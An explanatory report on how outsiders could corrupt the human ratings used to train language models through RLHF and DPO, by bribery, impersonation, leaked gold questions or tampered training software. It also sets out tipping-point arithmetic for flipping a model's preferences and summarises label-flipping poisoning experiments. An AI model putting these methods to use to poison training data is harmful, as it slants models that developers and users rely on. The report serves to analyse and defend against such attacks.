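# Corruption of human feedback data used for AI training, and remedies for it

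## What human feedback is and what counts as corrupting it

Human feedback is the recorded judgment of people who read an AI model's outputs and mark which ones they think are better. The companies that build large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) buy these judgments in bulk and train their models on them, because nobody knows how to write down a rule that picks out a good answer. Lambert observes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The people who judge the outputs are called annotators, labellers or evaluators, among other names, and this report uses "rater" for all of them.

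A model trained on raters' choices tends to produce more of what they chose, so outsiders have a motive to influence those choices. A software firm that wants chatbots to recommend its product, for example, might find it cheaper to pay fifty raters than to run an advertising campaign. Human feedback counts as corrupt here when someone outside the project privately contacts, pays, instructs or impersonates the people who give it. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have proved publicly that an outsider bought ratings, so much of the subject rests on experiments and analogies from law.

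### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a shop owner asks a chatbot which accounting program to buy. The chatbot generates two answers, A recommending one program and B recommending its rival. A rater reads both and records a preference. Some projects ask raters only which answer is better, while others ask for a point on a scale. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work that did not allow ties. Anthropic reduced the eight points to a binary choice before training, so a slight preference counted the same as a strong one.

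*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the rest of the process in four steps. Raters rank outputs. Where several people judged the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. The developer then fits a reward model to the result, and finally uses that reward model to retrain the language model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the records of which outputs each rater preferred are called preference data.

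A reward model is a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, a score, meant to predict how well raters would like the answer. Developers usually tie scores to choices with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,A)$ for the score of answer A to prompt $x$. Then the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

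The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability.

The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected. *Reward trainer*, a documentation page for the training library TRL, describes a standard tool that fits such a model to a preference dataset in a few lines of code.

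If many raters judge one pair and a fraction $p$ of them prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A 60% preference gives a gap of about 0.41, and a 90% preference gives about 2.2. A real reward model fits thousands of different pairs at once and will not match these values exactly, but it depends on the data in the same way. The scores reflect only the share of choices on each side and not the reasons for them, so a vote that someone bought counts as much as one that a rater thought about.

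In the last step, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the goal as maximising the expected score plus a further term, typically a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. The reward model scores answers that no rater saw, so a bias introduced by a few thousand comparisons can affect many conversations, though how far it spreads has to be measured.

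Direct preference optimization (DPO), an alternative method from 2023, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. As Manning's *Direct-alignment algorithms* stresses, DPO learns from the same data, so corrupt preferences still affect the model if a developer switches to it.

Lambert points out that the chosen answer in preference data is only the best of those shown to the rater, and that all of them may be wrong. For most comparisons, then, nobody has an answer key that could be used to catch a dishonest rater.

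### Who handles a rating

Developers rarely hire raters directly. Lambert writes that a developer usually signs a contract with a data vendor, agrees on detailed instructions with it, and receives ratings in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a contract of about half a million dollars. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the intermediaries between laboratories and the people who do the work. Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, for clients that have included OpenAI and Anthropic. It pays a $250 bonus to anyone who brings in another contractor.

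The best public view of what raters see came in September 2026, when the news site 404 Media published leaked material on an OpenAI programme known internally as Project Lily. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations to improve the chatbot's replies. A rater picks a task from a dashboard and only then sees the user's prompt, without a username but sometimes with a summary of what that user has asked before. The rater writes down what the user seems to want, then scores and critiques a set of replies that ChatGPT generated.

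Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete* relayed that raters compare four replies, note at least three points on which a reply fits or departs from the intended behaviour, and score each reply from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve). They judge tone, style and flattery. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* noted that they do not check facts beyond flagging obvious mistakes, which suggests that other teams do. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* relayed that a firm called Crossing Hurdles recruits some of the raters, that Mercor pays them, and that one of them earns more than $50 an hour. The same rater complained that the guidelines change often and have sometimes contradicted one another.

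A developer can easily turn scores from 1 to 7 into comparisons. Lambert describes a simple method that pairs the highest-scoring reply to a prompt with a lower-scoring one picked at random. With this method, a rater who lifts a favoured reply to the top of four decides which answer the model will learn to imitate, whatever the other three scores were.

A second article by Cox (2026), *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, describes OpenAI projects with more than 10,000 contractors, some of whom review the work of others. The reviewers' instructions cover how to catch raters who use AI tools to do the rating. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and very fast work. They are not allowed to run detection software, which their guide describes as unreliable, or to tell raters what made them suspicious. A bribed rater who writes carefully and takes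 a normal amount of time would show none of these signs.

So a developer may buy a rating from one firm, which pays a rater recruited by a second firm, and another person may check the rater's work. The developer, both firms and the checker can each have a legitimate reason to message the rater.

### Disagreement, carelessness, slanted instructions and corruption

Outside influence is only one of several reasons a rating can differ from what the developer expected. These reasons call for different responses, and a developer who confuses them will either punish honest people or miss dishonest ones.

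Honest disagreement comes first because it is the most common case and the easiest to mistake for something worse. Two conscientious raters can read the same pair of answers and choose differently because they want different things from a chatbot. Coyne argues that whether this disagreement is a defect depends on the raters' role. Agreement is a fair sign of quality when raters report a checkable fact, but developers should not expect much of it when raters represent a varied public. In that case, a measure that rewards agreement would discard the variety the project set out to collect.

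Carelessness is different because a careless rater would disown the choice on a second look. Casper and colleagues attribute it to limited time, fading attention and payment per item, which rewards haste. If honest raters split 60–40, raters who choose at random pull the result towards 50–50 but cannot push it past that point, however many of them join. But careless mistakes aren't always random. Casper and colleagues warn that raters' mistakes can be correlated, as when people who have to check answers against constraints start to prefer evasive ones.

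Developers can also build bias into the feedback themselves. Project Lily's guides tell raters to mark down flattery and replies in which the chatbot claims human experiences. Instructions like these bias the data, as the developer intends. The selection of raters can bias it too. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI favoured applicants whose judgments matched its researchers', which Casper and colleagues considered a clear selection effect. A developer could go further and tell raters to favour its own products. The resulting data might be indistinguishable from data that a briber had bought. The difference is that the people in charge of the project made the choice, and critics can hold them accountable for it. If they also advertise their raters as independent, they commit what Coyne calls misattribution, a public account of the feedback that does not match how the project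 runs.

An inquiry into corruption by an outside party needs precise definitions. An outside party is anyone with an interest in the ratings who has no authorised role in collecting them. A rating is compromised if it was given under an outside party's influence, or by someone other than the vetted rater, whether or not this changed the choice. The compromised share, ε, is the fraction of ratings on a given set of items that are compromised.

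The words "whether or not the choice changed" are the most open to objection, because they exclude even a rating that would have been the same without the money. The practical reason for excluding it is that nobody can observe what the rater would otherwise have chosen, and the rater, who might know, is no longer a reliable witness. There is also a reason of principle, which depends on what the rater was there to do.

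Two cases from Cox's second article are borderline under the definition. One contractor admitted using AI to do the work and lost the job. The judgment was not the vetted rater's own, so a developer has good reason to discard it, but no interested outsider steered it. Another contractor, who has worked on models for several companies, said they sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose. This is poisoning, the deliberate alteration of training data to change what a model learns, and Casper and colleagues had raised the possibility in 2023 that individual raters might do it. It is not outside corruption, because nobody else was involved. The contractor doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* gives a fuller quotation, in which the contractor added that it felt like "getting paid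 to make AI worse".

An outsider can also coordinate raters. Someone who pays fifty of them can have them all favor, or all reject, the same product, whereas a lone saboteur scatters bad choices over whatever tasks turn up. Standard descriptions of RLHF leave out this kind of coordination. In the formal model that Casper and colleagues set out, each piece of feedback depends on a human, an example and random noise. Adding raters averages out the noise but not the effect of a shared instruction.

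### Authorised instruction and private contact

Raters routinely receive instructions, so a rule against influencing them would shut a project down. Coyne quotes OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers, who wrote the labelling instructions and answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. Anthropic kept a Slack channel open for hard cases. Project Lily also has guides and Slack channels.

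Private contact is communication about the work between a rater and an outside party, outside the project's recorded channels. It can have the same content as a legitimate instruction. For example, "Prefer the shorter answer" is legitimate when it comes from the project lead, but not when it comes from a company whose own chatbot writes short answers. Most cases therefore depend on whether the sender has an authorised role in collecting the ratings and whether the message went where the project could see it.

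An employee of the developer can still count as an outside party. A salesperson whose bonus depends on how the chatbot describes a partner's product does, because they have an interest in the ratings and no role in collecting them. A journalist usually does not, because a reporter who wants to know how the work is done has no stake in which answer wins. Cox, for example, asks raters to message him on Signal from a non-work device, and the contractors he quoted had no permission to speak to the press. They may have broken their contracts, but treating every leak as tampering would use a rule about data to enforce secrecy.

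Private contact also doesn't prove that a rating is compromised, since a rater may receive an offer, refuse it and report it. Whether that rater's later choices count as suspect depends heavily on who has the burden of proof.

### What the contact damages

Coyne's paper is about how developers should design their projects, not about bribery, but its distinction between three jobs a rater might do provides the principled answer the definition needs. Coyne calls these jobs extension, evidence and authority, and a payment from an outsider is wrong in a different way in each.

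On the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to review. Coyne's leading example is InstructGPT, whose designers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. An outsider who pays such a rater for particular ratings wrongs the developer, on whose behalf the rater is supposed to act. If the rater happens to choose as the designers would have, that rating does not harm the data, but the developer can no longer trust the rater. Repair is also simple in principle because, on Coyne's account, designers have no reason not to overrule a judgment they dislike.

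The evidence model gives raters more independence. They tell the developer something it does not already know, either a fact (is this dosage right?) or what a community thinks (would people find this offensive?). Coyne reads Anthropic's early work this way, because the company let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Under this model, the payment destroys information, because a rater who will favour the product regardless is equally likely to choose it when it is the better answer and when it is the worse one. The developer therefore learns nothing from the choice, even when it is right. Paying many raters also removes the usual reason for trusting a majority, which is that its members judge separately, so a developer with fifty raters who follow one paymaster is counting the same opinion fifty times.

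On the authority model, raters matter because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", a random or representative group whose decisions bind the developer because the developer has agreed to defer to it. No single rater has this authority alone. The outsider's conduct is most like buying votes, and it wrongs the public whom the group represents. It wrongs them even if every bought vote would have gone the same way anyway, because the result's legitimacy came from how the group reached it. The developer cannot fix this by substituting its own view, because that would take back the authority it had handed over.

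The reply "no harm done, the answer was right" is therefore fair under extension, weak under evidence and irrelevant under authority. Most commercial projects never say which of these models they are using. Coyne finds that even a single instruction can leave this unclear. OpenAI told raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but the raters could not know whether to apply company policy, their own view or the community's. Coyne's remedy is to treat each quality separately, using extension for style, evidence for accuracy and offensiveness, and authority for political controversy. The shop owner's question involves both a matter of fact, whether a program can file a tax return, and a matter of preference, which program a shop owner would be happier with. A bribe aimed at that comparison corrupts the feedback on both.

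### A worked example

A hypothetical example puts numbers on these distinctions. A project employs 1,000 raters and collects three ratings for each of 100,000 comparisons. In 2,000 of those comparisons, one answer favours a particular company's product and the other favours a rival. Each honest rating has a 60% chance of going to the rival's answer, independently of the others. The company secretly wins over 50 of the raters, who then always choose the answer that favours its product but otherwise work normally.

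| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Ratings in the whole project | 300,000 |
| Average ratings per rater | 300 |
| Ratings on the company's product | 6,000 |
| Raters won over | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Compromised ratings on the product, if the project assigns work at random | about 300 |
| Compromised share ε on the product's comparisons | 5% |

Each bribed rater handles about 300 comparisons. Only six concern the product, and the rater judges the other 294 as honestly as anyone else. The bribed ratings make up 5% of the ratings on the product but 0.1% of all ratings in the project, so ε always refers to a stated set of items.

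The definition of a compromised rating covers all 300 ratings in the example, even those that didn't change. Honest raters choose the product 40% of the time, so about 120 of the 300 would have favoured it anyway, and about 180 actually changed. The developer cannot tell the two groups apart.

The value of ε depends heavily on random assignment. If raters could pick out the product's comparisons, the 50 could supply all 6,000 ratings by doing 120 each, well under half their normal workload, and ε would be 100%. Project Lily's raters choose a task before they see the prompt, which makes this harder, unless they can also decline a task after reading it.

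## Finding the ways outsiders can reach raters

In the worked example, the company influenced fifty raters by unspecified means. It could have bribed them, bought their accounts, placed its own people among them or gone through a manager at the vendor. A developer has to consider these routes separately, because they affect the ratings differently and a check that catches one can miss another.

### Four patterns in the data

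Suppose honest raters choose an answer with probability $p$, compromised raters choose it with probability $q$, and the compromised share is ε. The fraction of ratings that favour the answer is then, on average,

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\, q$$

In the worked example, honest raters choose the company's product 40% of the time, and 5% of raters are bribed (ε = 5%). The bribed raters always choose the product ($q$ = 1), which raises the overall fraction to 43%. They judge everything else honestly, so the bribery biases the data on only one topic.

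A constant bias affects all of a rater's work. If the same fifty raters favoured the shorter answer in every comparison, the bias would affect all 15,000 of their ratings instead of 300. Random noise has less effect, since raters who choose by coin toss have a $q$ of 50%, which moves the product's 40% only to 40.5%.

Copied answers may not move the average, because the chatbot or colleague supplying them may make much the same choices as honest raters, but they do make raters agree more often. Three independent raters who each have a 60% chance of choosing the rival will all agree on 28% of comparisons ($0.6^3 + 0.4^3$). If two of them copy the same source, and that source also picks the rival 60% of the time, that rises to 52% ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). A developer who treats agreement as a sign of quality would think the data had improved.

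### Payment and threats

A rater who takes a bribe or gives in to a threat needs to change only the choices that matter to the person behind it, so their feedback will probably be biased on one topic.

News coverage up to October 2026 includes no proven purchase of ratings, but this is limited reassurance because both sides of a bribe would want to hide it and developers have few ways to notice. Outsiders have tried to bribe or threaten people who do similar work.

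The closest case is from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI research conference whose reviewers score papers anonymously. In November 2025, a bug in OpenReview, the website that manages the reviewing, exposed the names of authors and reviewers. People exploited it to collect details of more than 10,000 papers, 45% of the conference's papers, and circulated them online. One person identified the reviewers of 600 papers in public comments. *ICLR 2026 Response to Security Incident* reports that people who were neither authors nor reviewers harassed and intimidated multiple reviewers and offered them bribes.

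*A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*, published after the selection ended, added that reviewers had felt pressured to change their scores and that many of the cases originated outside the research community. So outsiders do try to buy judgments when they learn who the judges are. Neither post gives the number of bribes or reports that anyone accepted one. ICLR reset every score to its value before the discussion period, which removed any change, whether it was bought, coerced or honest. Its reviewers were also researchers judging papers, not people paid to compare chatbot answers.

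Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta contractor dismissed threats to moderators by Ethiopia rebels* (2024) describes a Kenyan lawsuit in which content moderators alleged that they had been threatened. They were paid to decide which Facebook posts to remove, and worked for Sama, a contractor for Facebook's owner, Meta. One moderator swore in a court filing that the Oromo Liberation Army, an Ethiopian rebel group, had warned moderators to stop removing its posts or face "dire consequences". Another swore that he had received a message listing his and his colleagues' names and addresses.

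According to the filings, Sama first accused the moderators of inventing the messages, then agreed to investigate and moved one moderator to a safehouse. Sama said it could not comment, and neither Meta nor the rebels answered Reuters' questions. These are claims in a dispute over dismissals, and they concern moderation rather than the rating of AI outputs. They also do not establish that any moderator gave in to the threats. But the alleged demand covered only one group's posts, and bias on a single topic would begin with this kind of demand.

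Outsiders can reward raters with favours instead of money. Computer science conferences usually hide authors' names from reviewers and let reviewers bid for the papers they want to review. In a collusion ring, researchers who are both authors and reviewers tell one another which papers are theirs, try to get assigned to those papers and review them favourably. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes the arrangement as a quid pro quo.

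Three conferences held in 2019 found evidence of such practices, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’*. After the computer scientist Michael Littman wrote about the problem, many more scholars contacted him with their own accounts. He said there were also allegations of similar corruption in the review of US research grants.

Collusion rings in peer review are a documented case of private contact corrupting appointed judges. Members favor each other's papers but can review everyone else's work fairly, so a member's overall record can look ordinary. The comparison with AI raters is imperfect because ring members have their own papers to promote, while most raters have no stake in which chatbot answer wins unless an outsider gives them one.

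### Persuasion without payment

An outsider may also try to change raters' minds. The accounting software company could send them a "briefing" that explains why its rival handles tax returns badly. Raters who believed the briefing would still be rating in good faith, so the developer wouldn't detect its influence by asking them about bribes.

A briefing usually affects the data less than a bribe does, because persuaded raters still read the answers. If the briefing raised their chance of choosing the product from 40% to 55%, and they supplied 5% of the ratings, the product's overall share would rise only to 40.75%. A briefing about one product biases ratings on that topic, while one that argued for more cautious answers in general would bias them across all topics.

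Such a briefing is less clearly harmful than a bribe, since its claims may be true and may make the ratings more accurate. But the developer does not know the raters have read it and can't give the rival a chance to reply. ICLR's normal procedure avoids this problem by having authors answer their reviewers in a recorded discussion rather than by private email. An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a paper's reviews, reads both sides before recommending a decision.

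No outsider is publicly known to have briefed AI raters in this way. Such a briefing could easily go unnoticed, since it would leave no payment to trace and might look like ordinary marketing.

### Leaked instructions and test items

A leak can help people who want to corrupt ratings, though it doesn't change any ratings by itself. To check raters' work, developers can mix in gold questions, which are test items whose right answers they know with high confidence. A rater who has seen a leaked list of these questions can answer them correctly and rate everything else however they like. Raters who answer at random, or who have been bribed to favor certain answers, could then pass the check.

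In 2025, the data vendor Scale AI was managing work for major clients in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, according to a Business Insider investigation summarized in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025). Business Insider reviewed 85 documents containing thousands of pages, including at least seven confidential manuals on the weaknesses of Google's chatbot Bard and 700 prompts from an xAI project meant to improve conversation.

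Exposed spreadsheets listed the personal email addresses of Scale AI's contractors beside labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". Other files covered pay disputes and named people the company had banned by mistake. The exposure gave strangers a way to contact thousands of workers, including some who were suspected of cheating, perhaps wrongly.

Outsiders could also edit some of the documents. If one had altered the instructions, every rater who followed them would have skewed their ratings in the same direction while believing they were doing the job properly. The share of compromised raters could have approached 100% without the outsider contacting any of them. Ticong does not report that anyone did this, or that the files contained gold questions. Scale AI said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing.

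Mercor, a recruiter that supplies contractors to OpenAI and Anthropic, suffered a breach in 2026 after hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library for connecting software to AI services. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed it was one of thousands of companies affected.

The extortion group Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. It published samples that appeared to include Slack data and videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about these claims. If they are true, outsiders may have obtained instructions and contact details. Copying the data would not by itself change any ratings, and Nolan reports no altered ratings.

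### Sold and borrowed accounts

Vendors vet the person who opens an account, but somebody else may use it. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for AI training work. In online groups, people posing as recruiters try to buy and sell accounts for Outlier, CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific, among others. European accounts are attractive because they give workers elsewhere access to Western wages.

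Every rating from a sold account counts as compromised, but the data may hardly change if the buyer wants the wages and does the work conscientiously. A buyer who rushes or lacks the skill will add random noise, and one who gives the task to a chatbot will add copied answers. Someone promoting a product could use several accounts to bias the ratings on one topic, though AlgorithmWatch's evidence is about trade in accounts, not a plan to steer a model. Some rating sites let anyone vote, so an outsider doesn't need to buy an account. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found in a simulation that about a thousand votes could change a ranking.

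Noise and copied answers also arise without a sale. The magazine *Inc.* obtained internal Scale AI documents about Bulba Experts, a programme to train Google's AI systems that was supposed to employ specialists. Futurism, relaying the *Inc.* report, said that contributors flooded the programme with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents used "spam" to mean gibberish, false information and text generated by GPT models.

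The dismissals at OpenAI's contractors in 2026 are a more recent example of copied answers. One contractor told Cox that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught" using AI. Mercor told him that its contracts forbid this and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. These cases show that people who pass a vendor's vetting may still substitute AI for their own judgment, though no outsider is known to have influenced them.

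The contractor who admitted picking the worst answers on purpose also told Cox that they sometimes paid no attention and chose at random. Deliberate reversal does more damage than guessing. Raters who would honestly choose the product 40% of the time would choose it 60% of the time if they reversed every choice. With an ε of 5%, the recorded share would rise from 40% to 41%, twice the shift that random choice would cause.

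### False identities

An outsider can also join a project under somebody else's name. OpenReview's staff found 94 fake reviewer profiles in investigations between February and April 2024 and again in April 2025. Shah and colleagues explain that dishonest researchers signed up with another person's affiliation and publication record, tried to get assigned to their own papers and then reviewed them favourably. Some created several fake profiles to improve their chances of being assigned them.

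All 94 profiles had passed an email check, and 92 of the addresses belonged to reputable universities. Some conferences import reviewers from previous years automatically, so an undetected impostor could receive invitations indefinitely. The profiles are firm evidence that impostors have infiltrated a system that relies on judges' qualifications. Shah and colleagues do not report how many papers were accepted as a result, and the 94 include only the profiles that investigators caught.

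An impostor leaves extremely skewed ratings on a handful of items. To do this, the impostor has to get assigned the right papers, which bidding makes easier. In a project that assigns comparisons at random, an impostor would have to wait for the right ones to come up, like the bribed raters in the worked example.

Employees of the AI training company Mercor suspected that North Korean operatives had used stolen credentials to get around its identity checks, according to multiple sources cited in Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026). Even if the employees were right, that would not establish that the operatives gave slanted answers. They might have wanted wages, access to confidential projects or something else, and each motive would affect the data differently.

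### A manager at the vendor

Managers can influence many ratings at once because they may choose the raters, explain the instructions and approve the pay. An outsider with a manager's help could get favourable raters hired or slant the guidelines. If the manager also controlled assignments, they could send the product's comparisons to a few chosen people. Random assignment would then offer no protection, and ε on those comparisons could be 100% even if nearly everyone on the project was honest.

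Mercor's other scandal shows how much a manager can do without the client's knowledge. The company dismissed an early employee who was the lead manager on its Anthropic account. Former employees told Forbes that he had enrolled his father and brother as expert contractors and paid them several hundred thousand dollars labelled as bonuses. Someone reported him in late December 2025, after it emerged that Mercor had paid contractors more than it billed Anthropic on several projects. Two sources said Anthropic did not know about the incident. Mercor said it had recovered the money and that the fraud had cost its customers nothing.

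A former employee told Gazetteer, a San Francisco news site, that the manager had his father do most of the work on the project, which required PhD-level expertise in computer science. The employee also said that Mercor's payroll system could not pay contractors daily, so the manager often paid them through the payment app Venmo and recorded the money as "special bonuses". A bribe would be harder to spot in the accounts because irregular bonuses were already normal.

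If one person did most of the project, their preferences and mistakes would affect most of the data, much as a chatbot's would if many raters copied from it. Neither outlet's sources accuse the manager of slanting the data for anyone. The alleged motive was money for his family, and Forbes refers to data generation projects, which may not have involved comparing answers. The manager had an authorised role, so he was not an outsider. The case matters because an outsider could recruit someone in the same position, and a developer that monitored only its raters would have missed him.

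### Tampering with the training software

An outsider who can alter the software that processes ratings does not need to reach the raters. Entezami and Naseh (2025) tested such an attack in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, where "platform" means software that turns preference data into a trained model, such as the TRL library. The altered software contains a hidden classifier, a small model that looks for comparisons on the attacker's target topic. The software then swaps the chosen and rejected answers in some or all of those comparisons. It leaves every other comparison alone, so users working on other topics see nothing unusual.

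In their experiment, Entezami and Naseh imagined a user who wanted to make a chatbot less hateful. They took 6,192 comparisons from a public preference dataset. Their classifier marked about 1,550 of them, a quarter, as containing hate speech. They reversed different fractions of these and trained two small reward models on the results, one based on the language model DistilBERT and the other on GPT-2. They then measured how often each reward model predicted the recorded preferences in a separate test set.

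| Share of hate-speech comparisons reversed | Accuracy with DistilBERT | Accuracy with GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.74% | 66.65% |
| 25% | 63.66% | 65.61% |
| 50% | 62.67% | 66.00% |
| 75% | 59.90% | 63.01% |
| 100% | 59.08% | 63.36% |

Reversing half of the hate-speech comparisons changed an eighth of the whole dataset but lowered the GPT-2 reward model's overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. A developer who checked only overall accuracy could easily dismiss this drop. But the corrupted reward models generally scored texts on the targeted topic higher than the clean ones did, so they discouraged hateful text less.

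Entezami and Naseh also used the reward models to train three versions of GPT-2 with between 117 million and 762 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Reversing a quarter of the targeted comparisons was enough to shift the scores of the models' answers, though the pattern varied between models. These models are tiny by current standards, and a clean reward model judged the answers instead of people. The attack also had more data to work with than the one in the worked example, since hate speech made up a quarter of the comparisons and the product in the example appears in only 2%.

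As with bribery, the data is skewed on one topic, but in this case every rater may have been honest. If so, gold questions and interviews would reveal nothing wrong with them. To detect the problem, a developer would have to compare the training data with the choices the raters originally submitted.

No public incident matches this attack, but the LiteLLM breach shows that criminals can get malicious code into software that AI companies rely on and that developers typically download millions of times a day. That code was built to steal login credentials, and reports do not mention any change to preference data.

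## Estimating how far compromised ratings move a model

A developer who discovers that an outsider has compromised some of its raters needs to know how much harm their ratings could do. Part of the answer is arithmetic, and the rest depends on how training turns ratings into model behaviour. Researchers have studied this second part by corrupting public datasets and training small models on them.

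### The tipping point

In the worked example, the rival's accounting program is the honest favourite, with a share $p$ of 60%, and the bribed raters never choose it. Under the earlier formula for mixed ratings, its recorded share is simply the honest share diluted:

$$p_{\text{rec}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p$$

When the project assigns work at random, ε is 5% and the rival's share falls from 60% to 57%. The rival still wins.

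Now suppose that the project sends accounting questions to a pool of 200 specialists that includes all 50 bribed raters. The company hasn't bribed anyone new, but the raters it bribed now supply a quarter of the ratings on its product. With ε at 25%, the rival's share falls to 45% and the company's product wins.

The honest favourite loses its lead when $(1-\varepsilon)\,p$ drops to one half. Solving for ε gives the tipping point:

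$$\varepsilon^{*} = 1 - \frac{0.5}{p}$$

For $p$ = 60%, the company would need one sixth of the raters on its side. It would have to win over 167 of the 1,000 raters under random assignment, but only 34 of the 200 specialists if the work goes to them.

| Honest share for the favourite | Compromised share that produces a tie |
|---|---|
| 51% | 2.0% |
| 55% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 16.7% |
| 75% | 33.3% |
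| 90% | 44.4% |

Close contests are therefore cheap to overturn. They are also the ones where a dishonest vote looks most like honest disagreement.

This reversal isn't visible in the project-wide share. The specialist pool's 1,500 compromised ratings are only 0.5% of the project's 300,000, so a manager who heard that figure might reasonably think the problem is minor.

Bribed raters may sometimes choose the rival to avoid attracting attention. If they do so with probability $q$, the tipping point becomes $(p-0.5)/(p-q)$. Raters who choose the rival 30% of the time would have to supply a third of the ratings to force a tie, twice the share needed from raters who never choose it. The outsider therefore has to pay for more bribes to make each one harder to spot.

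A majority vote does not move the tipping point either, because it widens whatever lead already exists, including one created by dishonest ratings. If the project keeps only the majority choice from each set of three ratings, the rival wins about 65% of comparisons when all raters are honest, 60% when ε is 5% and 43% when ε is 25%.

In practice, the developer knows only the recorded share and has to work backwards to the honest one. If at most a fraction ε of the ratings are compromised, and the developer doesn't know which side the outsider backed, the honest share lies between $(p_{\text{rec}}-\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)$ and $p_{\text{rec}}/(1-\varepsilon)$. With a recorded share of 57% and ε at 5%, the honest share is between 55% and 60%, so the rival wins a majority of honest ratings anywhere in that range. With a recorded share of 45% and ε at 25%, the honest share could be anywhere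 from 27% to 60%, so the developer can't tell from the ratings alone which side honest raters preferred.

### How training can enlarge a small preference

A trained model doesn't simply repeat its raters' split. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, set out the standard formula for the model that RLHF would produce if training worked perfectly. For two answers A and B to a prompt $x$, it implies

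$$\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,A)-r(x,B)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the trained model gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before this stage of training, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The number $\tau$ sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a smaller $\tau$ means a weaker penalty.

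Suppose the starting model is equally likely to recommend either accounting program, and the reward model fits the ratings exactly. The score gap is then $\ln\frac{p_{\text{rec}}}{1-p_{\text{rec}}}$, and the odds that the trained model recommends the rival equal the raters' odds raised to the power $1/\tau$. The trained model therefore reproduces the raters' split when $\tau = 1$ and heavily exaggerates it when $\tau = 0.1$.

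| Compromised share ε | Rival's share of the ratings | Rival's share of the model's answers, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 98% |
| 5% | 57% | 94% |
| 16.7% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 45% | 12% |

The first few bribes barely change the answer the shop owner gets from the model, but more bribes flip it. Raising the share of compromised ratings from zero to 25% shifts the ratings by 15 percentage points and the model's answers by 86 percentage points.

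Real training is messier, because a model fits thousands of comparisons at once and developers stop before it reaches the ideal, but the predicted direction seems right. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) set the corresponding number in DPO to 0.1 for most of their experiments, and found that lowering it made their models easier to poison.

### Experiments on ordinary prompts

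The experiments measure altered labels, meaning comparisons in which somebody swapped the winner and the loser. In the worked example, only 60% of the bribed ratings are altered, so an ε of 25% means that 15% of the labels are altered.

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) reported an early test that aimed to make a chatbot long-winded, which would raise costs wherever providers charge by length. They used LLaMA-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and altered 5% of the harmlessness labels in a public dataset of 330,000 entries. The poisoned model's answers averaged 86 tokens (word fragments), compared with 63 for the clean model, and were longer on 73% of the test prompts.

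A cruder attack, which altered the same number of suitable labels at random, raised the average answer length to 74 tokens and produced longer answers on 57% of prompts. This random attack is probably a better guide to what bribed raters could do, because they see only their own tasks and can't search a whole dataset for the most useful labels.

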